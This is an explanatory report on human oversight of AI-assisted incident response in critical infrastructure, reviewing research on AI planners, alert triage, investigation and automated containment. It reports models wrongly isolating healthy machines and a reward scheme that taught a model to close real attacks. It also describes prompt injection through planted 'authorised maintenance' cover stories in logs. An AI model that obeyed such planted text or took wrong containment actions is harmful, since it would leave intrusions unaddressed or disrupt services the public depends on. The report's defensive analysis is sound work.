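# Human oversight and built-in safeguards in AI-assisted incident response for critical infrastructure

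## What happens when critical infrastructure is attacked, and where does AI enter the response?

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, health care and communications. Computers run much of the equipment in these systems, so someone who breaks into the computers may be able to stop the service or damage the machinery. Incident response means detecting such a break-in, limiting the harm and restoring normal operation. Operators now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work, from ranking alarms to disconnecting machines without human approval. How much they can safely hand over to AI depends heavily on what the computers control.

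An attack on physical equipment can start on a company's business network. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), revision 3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) incident-response guide, Special Publication 800-61, gives the example of an intruder who breaks into that network, steals credentials and uses them to order industrial control systems to shut down or destroy critical components. Responders to such an intrusion have to work on both business computers and industrial control systems, and a measure that is harmless on one can be dangerous on the other.

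### Office computers and plant computers

Information technology (IT) includes laptops, email, billing and customer records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a controller that opens a valve when a tank runs low. OT was once largely isolated because it ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Companies then installed standard networking equipment in their plants and connected the plants to business networks, partly for remote access, which removed much of that isolation.

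NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) compares the priorities of IT and OT systems. IT usually puts the confidentiality and integrity of data first and can tolerate a short outage. In OT, human safety comes first and protection of the process second. NIST states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable." Even momentary downtime may be unacceptable in OT, so plant owners often have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. OT components last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for IT components, and some run operating systems that are no longer patched. Many lack the memory for security software, and an owner who installs it without the vendor's approval can lose the vendor's support. Password rules also need care, because a password that keeps out an intruder may delay an operator in an emergency.

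Safety here means functional safety, the protection of people, property and the environment from dangerous behaviour of physical equipment. It is distinct from cyber security, since a plant can run safely with malware on its computers, and a tank can overflow when there is no malware.

Engineers commonly sort the equipment into the numbered levels of the Purdue model. Level 0 is the sensors, pumps and valves that touch the process. Level 1 is the controllers that regulate them. Level 2 holds the screens and supervisory software for one process, and level 3 holds the systems that serve a whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business and corporate networks. Firewalls usually separate the levels. In a well-configured plant, they pass traffic only between adjacent levels, so an office laptop at level 4 cannot send a command straight to a controller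 at level 1. Many plants add a buffer zone between the office and plant networks, where outside connections must stop before going further.

Consider a fictional water utility that supplies a town of 80,000 people. Its equipment looks like this:

| Part of the utility | Purdue level | What it does | What responders lose if they cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptops | 4 | Email, billing, work orders | Office work; the water keeps flowing |
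| Remote-access gateway | Buffer zone between 3 and 4 | Lets vendors and on-call staff log in from outside | Remote help; somebody has to drive to the site |
| Engineering workstation | 3 | Engineers use it to change the controllers' programs | Program changes; the controllers run on with what they have |
| Operator screens | 2 | Show flows, tank levels and chlorine; operators adjust settings here | The operators' view of the process; they must read gauges by hand |
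| Chemical dosing controllers | 1 | Regulate the pumps that add chlorine and correct acidity | Automatic dosing, which may stop or freeze at its last value |
| Independent safety system | Separate from the control chain | Shuts the dosing line if a chemical reading passes a set limit | The last automatic protection against overdosing |

The last row is a safety instrumented system, an independent control system that brings a plant to a safe state when a set limit is crossed. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls should not disable it. Designers used to keep such systems physically separate from everything else. Some modern ones exchange data with the control system or share a device with it, which is convenient but gives an attacker another route in. According to NIST, safety instrumented systems are found mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear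 plants. The example utility has a small, fully separate one because its dosing line could injure people.

### How ordinary countermeasures do harm

When an office laptop has a problem, the technician disconnects it, reboots it or installs a patch. In a plant, each of these steps can cause the damage the responder is trying to prevent. NIST has collected cases of this, none of which involved an attacker.

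In one incident, a technician ran a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to find out which ones respond. The network controlled nine-foot robotic arms, and one arm, whose controller had been on standby, became active and swung 180 degrees. A similar sweep in a chip factory, run only to make an inventory, froze a control system and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. A natural gas utility hired consultants to test the defences of its office network, and they strayed into a part connected directly to the supervisory control system. The system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

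Patches and reboots have caused worse damage. At NASA, a security patch and its reboot stopped a large engineering oven. A fire followed and destroyed spacecraft hardware, and nobody discovered it for three and a half hours because the reboot had also interfered with the alarm. In 2008, a software update on one computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia reset data on the control system when the computer restarted. The plant's safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in the cooling water reservoirs and shut the plant down for 48 hours.

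NIST does not report how often such work goes wrong, so the cases show only how it can happen. The Hatch case is still the most instructive for incident response, because every component did roughly what its designers intended. The person installing the update could not have predicted the result from the computer alone. The same is true at the water utility. If someone reboots a dosing controller, the pump may stop and send undisinfected water into the mains, or it may keep running at its last setting. The outcome depends on choices an engineer made years ago, which do not appear in any network alert.

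Doing nothing is also risky. An intruder who controls the dosing pumps can make them do anything they are capable of, up to the limit at which the safety system steps in. NIST accepts that responders will sometimes have to shut down a process or cut communications, and asks that they understand the consequences first. An incident confined to the office network can also force a plant to disconnect or shut down if production relies on a business application.

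### Who is involved

Usually, no one person understands both the attack and the physical process it affects. The security operations centre (SOC) watches for, investigates and responds to cyber attacks, and its analysts are the first to look at an alert. Many organisations hire an outside company for this, so the analyst may never have seen the plant. The shift operator runs the treatment process from the operator screens, knows which pumps are out for repair, and can switch equipment to manual.

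A safety engineer determines in advance which plant states are dangerous and sets the limits at which the safety system acts. The incident commander runs the response and settles conflicts between the others. NIST borrows this title from American emergency management, while Nelson and colleagues use "incident lead" for a similar role. Senior managers often keep the largest decisions for themselves, such as whether to shut down a critical service.

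These people are rarely in the same place. Much OT equipment is at remote sites without permanent staff, and NIST advises planners to allow for travel time. At three in the morning, the water utility has one shift operator on site, an analyst at a contractor's office in another city, and a safety engineer asleep at home.

### The response cycle

Until recently, NIST described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. That model dates from 2012, when incidents were relatively rare and a team could usually resolve one in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues reorganized incident response around the six Functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security outcomes. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is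 part of everyday risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from any stage now feed back into all the others as soon as someone notices them, not only at the end.

In an attack on the water utility, for example, an intruder obtains a vendor's password and logs in through the remote-access gateway at night. He then moves on to the engineering workstation, where he can rewrite the dosing controllers' programs.

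The utility's options depend first on how it has prepared. An incident response plan sets out who does what, and on whose authority, when an attack or failure occurs. A playbook is the step-by-step procedure within the plan for one kind of incident. Nelson and colleagues note that most incident response policies also name the roles that may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. If the utility hasn't settled in advance whether a contractor's analyst may close the gateway, it will have to decide during the incident.

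Detection starts with events, which are any observable occurrences on a computer or network, such as logins. A single organisation produces far more of them than people can read, so analysts rely on security information and event management (SIEM) software, which collects records from many machines, looks for related entries and raises alerts. Tonight the SIEM holds a record of a vendor login at an unusual hour, followed by a connection to the engineering workstation. Either could be legitimate maintenance.

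In the analysis stage, responders use criteria written beforehand to decide whether an event is an incident. It counts as one when it actually or imminently threatens information or systems without lawful authority, or breaks the law or the organisation's own security rules. Responders also estimate how far the intruder has got and rank the incident against any others under way, using factors such as how critical the affected equipment is and how hard recovery would be. Nelson and colleagues consider this ranking perhaps the most critical decision in the process. They warn against a superficial search for other compromised machines, because an undetected intruder can stay on one indefinitely.

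Containment means stopping an attack from spreading. The utility's responders could disable the vendor's account, close the gateway, isolate the engineering workstation or stop automatic dosing. The closer a measure is to the water treatment process, the greater its possible side effects. Responders also decide how long each measure should last, since a plant may be able to tolerate a workaround for two hours but not for two weeks. Some teams leave an intruder in place for a while to gather evidence, which is risky in any organisation and much riskier when the intruder is close to the controls of a chlorine pump.

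Eradication removes malware, stolen accounts, and the weakness that let the attacker in. During recovery, which may overlap with the earlier work, staff check that backups are clean and then restore systems from them. At the utility, this would include comparing each dosing program with a trusted copy and testing the water before anyone returns the pumps to automatic control. The learning phase formally closes the incident with a written report, but the utility should have changed how vendors log in long before then.

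Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software automate some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected machine to an isolated network, provided that human handlers can also choose and perform these actions themselves. Their advice is for organisations in general, and in a plant it conflicts with the cases that NIST collected. Most of the difficulty with AI in this field comes from that conflict.

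### Scripts, models and agents

Automation in incident response is much older than today's AI tools. Many SOCs use fixed scripts, often in products known as security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tools. A script might disable any account that logs in from two continents within an hour. An engineer can read the script line by line before switching it on, and it gives the same output for the same input. Most of the logic in a plant's controllers and safety systems works the same way.

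Developers fit machine-learning models to data instead of writing the rules themselves. An anomaly detector trained on a plant's normal traffic flags whatever departs from it, which is relatively easy because OT traffic is more repetitive than office traffic. Large language models are machine-learning models that produce text in reply to a prompt. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

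An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. A person sets the goal and permissions, and the agent works out the steps, sometimes creating other agents for parts of the task. Unlike a script's actions, an agent's cannot be listed in advance. Some products combine the two, with an agent launching a fixed script or a script calling a language model at one step. For a plant, the important question is whether any step between the alert and the action is unpredictable.

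According to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries, predictive models typically work at Purdue levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. Keeping language models at the higher levels only partly limits the risk, because an agent's reach depends on its credentials. An agent that runs in the SOC with administrator rights over the gateway can cut the water utility off from its vendors without touching a level 1 device.

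### Four uses of AI, and where the person stands

AI can sort alerts, investigate, propose actions or execute them. The uses differ in what a mistake does.

Sorting means deciding which alerts an analyst sees first, or at all. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* describes a scenario in which a platform combines identity, device, network and cloud records and gives analysts a ranked list of incidents. The analysts come to trust it to suppress false alarms. If such a platform at the water utility classifies the vendor's night login as routine maintenance, nobody investigates it, and no later safeguard takes effect.

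Investigators piece together what happened from alerts, logs and traces on disk. An AI model can search these in minutes, while an analyst would take much longer. The characteristic failure is a coherent but wrong account, for example that the intruder stopped at the gateway when they had gone further.

When AI proposes an action, a person still has to choose whether to take it. For uncertain cases, the Australian Cyber Security Centre envisages human responders reviewing AI suggestions that follow the organisation's playbooks. At the utility, the AI might suggest isolating the engineering workstation. It might equally suggest rebooting a dosing controller, which is sound advice for an office server but not necessarily for a controller.

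Executing means that the AI changes something itself. The advantage is speed, especially when several incidents happen at once and there are few responders. But executing is also the only one of the four in which an error can reach the equipment without a person acting on it first.

Three terms describe a person's role when an AI system acts. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. For example, if an agent at the utility concludes that it should close the gateway, the analyst first gets a request to approve or reject. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. In this case, the agent closes the gateway and the analyst gets a message and can reopen it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody is in a position to intervene, though someone may read the log afterwards. The agent closes the gateway,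 and the day shift learns of it only when a vendor calls to complain.

These labels apply to actions, so one product can carry all three at once, depending on what it is doing. On-the-loop oversight is only as useful as a person's ability to undo the action. For example, an analyst can reopen a gateway in seconds but can't recall water that has already left the plant.

The utility's safety system has always been able to shut the dosing line without the operator's approval. Hardly anyone objects, because engineers set the shutdown limit in advance, gave the system only one action, and established that a closed line is a safe state. An AI agent that chooses its own countermeasure has none of these assurances unless someone builds them in.

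## How well does AI investigate attacks and choose countermeasures?

In recent tests, language models usually found the main intrusion and proposed a sensible first step. They did much worse at finding everything the attacker had left behind and at leaving healthy machines alone. When they sorted alerts, they discarded real attacks along with the false alarms. Nearly all of these tests used simulated or recorded attacks on office and cloud computers, so they are weak evidence about how the models would perform in a plant.

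### From logs to a plan

A response system built on a language model starts by collecting login and network connection records, alerts from detection software, and usually a short description of the network. From this text, the model estimates what the attacker has done so far and how much of the response remains. It then proposes an action, predicts how the situation would change, and proposes the next action. The output is an ordered list of steps for a person to review or for software to carry out.

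At the water utility, the input would include the vendor's night login and the connection to the engineering workstation. A model might infer that someone stole the vendor's password and has reached Purdue level 3. It might then propose closing the gateway, copying the workstation's disk as evidence and comparing the dosing programs with a trusted copy. If the intruder has also reached the operator screens, the plan leaves them out from the first step.

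The cheapest way to build such a system is to write detailed instructions for a large general-purpose model. Two research groups that share a member have tried to do better by training a small model for the job and making it simulate each action's consequences before recommending one.

### A planner that simulates its own suggestions

*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) describes a planner built on a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the full-size DeepSeek-R1. The small model runs on ordinary graphics cards, which would suit an operator that doesn't want to send plant logs to an outside AI company.

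The researchers first fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training on examples of one task. Each of the 68,000 examples pairs an incident with a correct answer, either the next action to take or the state of the response after an action. Only 500 examples came from attacks on the researchers' own test network. Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3 wrote the rest in the same style.

The second component, retrieval, extracts identifiers from the logs, such as the catalogue number of a software vulnerability, looks them up in outside databases and adds the results to the prompt. In Hammar and colleagues' example, a model with training data up to 2020 can only suggest isolating the machine in response to a vulnerability from 2021. With the retrieved text, it suggests measures specific to that vulnerability.

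The third is lookahead. The planner tracks whether the attack has been contained, its scope assessed, the evidence preserved, the attacker evicted, the system hardened against a repeat, and service restored. Recovery is complete when all six are done. At each step, the model generates three candidate actions and simulates the rest of the response three times for each. The planner recommends the candidate whose simulated recoveries took the fewest steps on average.

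#### The bound on hallucinated actions

A hallucination is usually a fluent but false output. Hammar and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which an action is hallucinated if it leaves the expected number of remaining steps unchanged. Their guarantee has two parts. Suppose first that at least one of the N candidate actions is useful. The planner will then pick a useful one if

δ > 2ηJ(K + 1)

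Here δ is the smallest number of steps that any useful action saves. The error η measures how far the model's predictions of the next state differ from what would really happen, and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. J is the longest expected recovery from any state, and K is the longest according to the model's estimates. The proof also assumes that J and K are finite and that the planner runs enough simulations for their averages to be accurate.

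The other part covers the chance that all N candidates are useless. If the model produces a useless action with probability h, and each candidate is an independent draw, that chance is h^N, which shrinks quickly as N grows. Because h is unknown, the researchers estimate it by checking a sample of L actions. The probability that the true rate exceeds the estimate by ε or more is at most e^(−2ε²L).

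With the paper's sample of L = 30 actions, the margin at 99% confidence is about 0.28. If 3 of the 30 were useless, the true rate could be as high as 0.38, and three candidates would all be useless at most about 5% of the time. That would be a fairly good guarantee, at least for incidents like the sampled ones.

The condition on δ is much harder to satisfy. If recovery takes ten steps and a useful action saves one, η must be below about 0.0045, so the model's forecasts must be almost perfect. In the experiment, the rate of hallucinated actions stayed under the theoretical bound but fell roughly linearly, not exponentially, as N grew. Hammar and colleagues think this shows that their system did not fully meet the condition, which they attribute to the small number of simulations.

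The bigger problem for a plant is that the bound applies to useless actions, not harmful ones. None of the six items records damage to a physical process. Stopping the chlorine pumps to keep an intruder from using them would change "containment" to "yes" and count as progress.

#### What "recovery" meant in the tests

The tests used logs from 25 incidents in four published data sets of attacks on Windows and Linux machines, plus five false alarms. Hammar and colleagues compared each plan with a reference answer and measured "recovery time" as a number of actions, counting an action twice if it included unnecessary steps. They did not restore any systems or measure elapsed time. By the developers' figures, the planner averaged 13.5 actions, against 16.2 for Gemini 2.5, 17.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.3 for o3. Their headline figure of "up to 22%" faster recovery matches the comparison with o3.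 Against Gemini 2.5, the best of the three, the advantage is 17%.

The planner failed to reach full recovery in 3.0% of cases, slightly less often than Gemini 2.5 at 3.3%. Fine-tuning and lookahead contributed most of the gain in speed. The average recovery time rose to 25.7 without fine-tuning and 20.9 without lookahead, but only to 14.7 without retrieval.

Hammar and colleagues report that 8.4% of their planner's actions were ineffective, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 2.5. In all of their comparisons with these models, the figure is about five lower than the recovery time, and a correct plan in these data has roughly five actions. That pattern would make more sense if the figure were a count of wasted steps rather than a percentage. In that case, more than half of the planner's average "recovery time" is waste. Hammar and colleagues advise that a person should validate the planner's actions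 before execution in most cases.

### An agent that revises its picture of the attack

The planner works from its initial assessment of the incident, whereas the agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026) can revise its assessment. The paper treats the response as a partially observable decision problem, in which the decision-maker never sees the true state of the network and has to infer it from clues such as alerts.

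The agent first guesses the attacker's tactics from the logs and estimates which of the six items are complete. It then generates three candidate actions, simulates each to the end and chooses the one with the lowest cost, much as the 2025 planner does. It also predicts which alerts should appear after the action. If the real alerts differ markedly from the prediction, the agent queries a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for a more likely set of tactics and plans again. At the utility, for instance, closing the gateway should end the suspicious traffic to the engineering workstation. If the traffic continues, the intruder has another way in, and the agent should drop its first explanation.

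Gao and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples from the collection Hammar's group built. On 17,600 other examples, its prediction of the response's state was exactly right 98% of the time. If the true next state is certain, that accuracy corresponds to an η of about 0.04, roughly nine times too high for the ten-step case above. The model predicted alerts less well, scoring 0.74 to 0.88 (1 is perfect) for the most common attack patterns and 0.57 for normal activity, which produces false alarms with no pattern to learn.

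For the final comparison, the developers used the same four data sets and three rival models as before. The mathematical model measures recovery in minutes, but the test counted one unit for each action, one more for each superfluous step, and 20 for a plan that never reached full recovery. On this measure, the developers report recovery up to 23% faster than the rivals, with similar failure rates. GPT-5.2 decided which steps were superfluous, although it also advises the agent during planning. The two studies share an author, training data and test data, so together they amount to about one and a half independent results.

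Revising tactics, the main novelty, helped only modestly. Gao and colleagues suspect that the incidents, typically five actions long, were too short for it to matter. A more basic difficulty is that a recorded log contains only what happened after the original response, not what would have followed a different one. The agent was also slow. It took about 20 minutes to produce a five-action plan on one high-end graphics card, while Hammar and colleagues point out that ransomware may spread or start encrypting machines within a few minutes.

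Other developers divide the work among several models or model sessions. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, describes designs in which specialised agents pass messages, share a memory or follow instructions from a coordinating agent. In a related approach, systems such as IRCopilot (Lin and colleagues, 2025) split the response into subtasks and prompt the model separately for each. According to Gao and colleagues, these systems need elaborate prompts to limit hallucination and to carry earlier findings from one subtask to the next.

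### Sorting alerts

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Atani, 2025) describes junior SOC analysts sorting through large numbers of mostly false alarms and passing the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. The work is monotonous, and turnover is high. A model that removed the false alarms without discarding real ones would save a great deal of labour.

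Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested AI triage in a simulated company with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 events a day. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and two Gemini models then decided which alerts to close. False alarms fell from about 33 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks the conventional software had caught, Gemini 4 left 12 (31%) with no alert in the analysts' queue, and a smaller Gemini model left 17 (44%). Letting Gemini 4 investigate with tools reduced its missed attacks to 9 but produced more false alarms.

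The result improved when a fixed rule limited which alerts the model could close. In Canale's recommended design, the highest-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model may close the rest only when it outputs a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. On three new periods, generated after Canale had finalized the design, the model missed four attacks. Canale tested his own design and describes the simulator as a best case because every system in it keeps complete logs.

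Canale also tried to improve a small model through reinforcement learning, but the model got worse. Before this training, it wrongly closed 36% of alerts for types of attack it had not been trained on. Afterwards, it closed more of them in every one of six runs, between 43% and 86%. The reward for the verdict was +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and 0 for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the average reward is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to an analyst, so closing has the higher average reward when p is below 0.4. Canale offers this only as a likely explanation for the decline. Still, a utility that trained its own model with this reward would teach it to close an alert about a vendor login even if there were a one-in-three chance that the login was an intruder's.

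The stages before the language model were also poor at detecting new kinds of attack. The full system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned its rules for, and 17% of the types he had held back. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, his systems found the activity of a team simulating an attacker only once within the allowed number of false alarms.

### Investigating a compromised machine

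Once an analyst accepts that an alert is real, someone has to find out what the intruder did. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested 23 language models on this task. The researchers attacked ten cloud machines over a network and saved a copy of each disk. For each machine, the models received the disk copy and a security product's alerts and scan results, and had to reconstruct the attack and write a repair plan. Three other language models then marked the reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

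Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, averaging 72.4% across detection and planning. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten machines. The models reliably found problems that an alert had flagged, but did worse when they had to search the disk unprompted. Average detection was 75.4% for the intruder's files, processes and similar traces, but 58.8% for persistence mechanisms, the hidden settings that let an intruder return after a cleanup. If a model misses one, staff may reconnect a machine that the attacker still controls.

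Every model scored lower on planning than on detection, and for GPT-5.5 the gap was 34.7 points. Wang and colleagues observe that the models tend to propose the obvious first fix and leave out the rest of the repair. The models only wrote their plans, so the test could not show whether a proposed command would have broken something. In eight of the ten cases, the attacker's techniques included hijacking the machine's computing power, which is typically done to mine cryptocurrency. An intruder who wants to alter a chlorine dose would probably leave different traces.

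### Wrong containment

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on wrong countermeasures, using a simulation in which the models carried out containment themselves. An attacker sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines and tries to steal data. The defending model has 15 steps to read logs, emails and alerts, and can isolate a machine, block an internet domain or reset a user's account. Barnes ran 40 episodes with each of four models and scored their actions, regardless of what they wrote in their reports.

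| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with at least one wrong containment | Wrong containment, among episodes where the model acted | Containments made after checking trusted evidence on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |

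When the models acted, they acted against the real threat, but usually against something harmless as well. About three in ten containments were wrong. On average, GPT-5.2 made its first containment around the fourth step and Sonnet 4.5 around the eleventh.

Sonnet's rate of wrong containment is lower in large part because it contained nothing in some episodes. When it did act, it hit a wrong target about as often as DeepSeek, as the fourth column (the third divided by the second) shows. This makes Barnes's interpretation of the lower rate as a sign of partial restraint less convincing.

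The study is small, and its single author works for the company that built the test. It reports 20 standard scenarios in one place and 40 in another, so some of the episodes may be repeats. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The study has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether an analyst with 15 steps would have done better. The developers of all four models have since released newer ones. The test by Wang and colleagues includes some of these but executes no actions, so it cannot show whether they are more careful.

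The two studies suggest that models leave out necessary steps when they write a repair plan and take unnecessary ones when they have access to containment tools. At the utility, the same system could leave the intruder's hidden login on the engineering workstation and also cut off the operator screens, which the intruder had never touched.

### Three ways the models fail

**Invented commands or facts.** A model may recommend a command that the dosing controller does not support, or cite a maintenance record that does not exist. When Canale had models sort alerts, he required them to list the events behind each verdict, and none listed an event that was missing from the evidence. The smaller Gemini model gave identical verdicts when he repeated a run of 169 alerts. But a model can cite the records accurately and still close the alert for a real attack. Software can check fairly easily whether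 an event or a machine exists, but checking whether an action is wise is much harder.

A long incident produces more text than a model can use well. Gao and colleagues describe models losing track of earlier findings as new ones pile up, until the response becomes incoherent. For example, an agent might establish in the first hour that the intruder had tampered with the utility's backup server, then on the second day recommend restoring the engineering workstation from that server. Gao and colleagues' own five-action incidents are too short to measure this. In tests by Wang and colleagues, detection and repair were especially incomplete for attacks with more stages. Models losing track of findings could explain this, but longer attacks also leave more to find.

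Attackers write part of what a response system reads, including file names, email text and the names that programs give themselves in logs. They can plant instructions in this text, an attack called prompt injection. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to a failure to keep instructions separate from data. Unlike an ordinary program, which treats a file name as data, a language model receives the file name and its operator's instructions as one stream of text, and may follow instructions planted in the file name.

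Crude attempts to manipulate the model with planted text mostly fail. In Barnes's simulation, text that openly told the model to change its behaviour altered its actions in 0% to 7% of cases, while text written to fit the situation did so in 15% to 25%. Canale had another model play an attacker who rewrites the planted text after each failure. Within eight attempts, the smaller Gemini model closed 56% of the attacks it would otherwise have kept open. Gemini 4 closed 17% within four attempts.

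The planted text that worked was a cover story, such as a claim that the activity was authorised maintenance. Telling the model to treat log fields as data doesn't help much, because it can treat a false explanation as data and still believe it. A human analyst can phone the vendor to check the explanation. Canale's fixed rules also gave some protection. In seven attempts against his full design, the attacker never removed an attack from the queue, because each attack had also raised an alert that the planted text could not reach.

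### What the tests leave out

These tests use servers, laptops and cloud hosts, and none includes a plant controller, an operator screen or a physical process. A wrong action in them would at most interrupt a business service, so they don't measure how often a model would propose something dangerous in OT.

The reference answers would be poor advice in many plants. Both planning studies used the same data sets, which include a ransomware infection on a network of Windows XP servers. According to Hammar and colleagues, the correct response starts with unplugging the infected server and later includes upgrading every server to a modern operating system. In a plant, unplugging that server could leave operators unable to monitor the process, and the upgrade could take weeks to arrange. A model that scores well on these data has learned responses suited to office IT.

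The tests also include no results from operators who used such a system in real incidents. Hammar and colleagues name a trial with security operators as the main next step for their work. The studies are difficult to compare, a problem Nie and colleagues found across the wider research on security agents. They conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but whose authority has no firm limits and whose behaviour is hard to audit.

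Counting actions also leaves out the delays that matter most outside an office. The planning tests count unplugging a server as one action, whether the machine is in the next room or in an unstaffed pumping station an hour's drive away.

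## Why should people keep the authority to decide, and what speaks against it?

In the simulations, models with containment tools often acted against healthy machines, which is a good reason not to let them run unsupervised in a plant. But staff have also misread attacks on real plants, sometimes badly. The better arguments for human authority don't depend on people being smarter than the software.

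### What operators know

An AI can weigh only the information that reaches it. At the water utility, it would see the vendor's login and the tank levels, but it would not know, as the shift operator does, that a contractor is replacing a pump this week and that the hospital on the east side has no storage tank of its own. According to an undated article from the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, software that blocks commands automatically could mistake a legitimate command for an attack and stop an engineering or safety action halfway.

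But the utility could give the AI much of this knowledge by connecting its maintenance calendar and marking the hospital on the network description. The operator would then have an advantage only in what nobody had thought to write down. Local knowledge can also mislead, as it did in Poland.

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck about 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and two combined heat and power plants. The smaller plant heats the homes of about 50,000 people. The fullest account of what happened there is *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026 by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident response teams. At about 7:00 on the morning of the attacks, a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water stopped. Because maintenance was under way, staff assumed that a contractor's engineer had made a mistake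 and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska knew of the other attacks that day and handled the event as a possible attack. The evidence supported this. According to plant staff, someone had stopped the controllers and set a password that kept the operators from restarting them.

In Canale's tests, false claims of authorised maintenance persuaded models to close alerts about real attacks. In this case, real maintenance similarly misled experienced people, without any effort by the attacker. The investigators who reached the right conclusion knew less about the plant but more about what was happening elsewhere. The case is compatible with giving operators a veto over measures that affect the process, but it is weak support for letting them decide alone whether an attack is happening.

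The same operators ended the outage quickly by resetting the controllers to factory settings and loading backup copies of the programs, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. However, the resets erased the controllers' logs, which the manufacturer could not recover, and the intruder was still in the network when the recovery began.

### Harm that nobody can undo

One argument for human authority is that a person should decide whenever a mistake could injure someone or have irreversible effects. The objection is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If an intruder reaches the dosing pumps while the analyst is still reading the approval request, the delay may lead to injuries. A rule to ask before doing anything irreversible gives no guidance when acting and waiting are both irreversible.

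Colonial Pipeline faced this choice in May 2021. Its chief executive, Joseph Blount, described the morning to a committee of the US House of Representatives (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). Just before 5:00, an employee found a ransom note on a system in the IT network and told the operations supervisor in the control centre. The supervisor ordered a halt to keep the malware from reaching the OT network. Staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were closed.

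When Blount testified a month later, the investigation had found the intrusion only in the IT network. By then the precautionary shutdown had already led to fuel shortages. The pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and Colonial did not begin returning all its lines to service until the evening of 12 May. People bought fuel in a panic, and nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out. In the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), Blount defended the shutdown to senators, saying that even a one percent chance of a compromised OT system would have justified it.

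That is a claim about proportions. Let p be the probability that the intruder has reached the controls, D the damage that would follow, and C the cost of the shutdown. If the shutdown prevents the damage entirely, it is worthwhile when

pD > C

At p = 0.01, D must be more than a hundred times C. That may well be true for a petrol pipeline, but it is less obvious for a town's water supply, because shutting it down can itself make people ill.

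An AI could have helped to estimate p. According to KTVZ's *Colonial Pipeline CEO defends his handling of ransomware attack*, Blount said that establishing the extent of the damage would have taken days even with the company's backups, and a model that searches logs in minutes might have shortened that. But logs don't record how much a week without fuel matters compared with a ruptured pipeline. Someone has to make that judgement on behalf of the drivers, airports and ambulance services that depend on the line. At Colonial, a supervisor had to make it before dawn, and Blount acknowledged that the company had no dedicated plan for ransomware. The case shows why people should make this judgement, but also that the person on duty can be poorly placed to do so.

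### Crises that nobody has modelled

AI models learn from past events, which limits how well they can handle the worst crises, because these are rare and unlike one another. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that this limit is structural, so better technology will not remove it. They distinguish variation that statistics can represent from surprise, in which a small disruption sets off failures across connected systems. Electricity and communications networks often spread such failures because so much else depends on them. In a situation that no rule covers, an automated system may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They argue that people are still better at reading the context, weighing right and wrong, and improvising.

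Sharma and Pursiainen offer no measurements for this, and they state the main objection themselves. Under stress and with too much information, people misjudge more often, notice less and tolerate less complexity. A crisis that is new to the model is also usually new to the shift operator.

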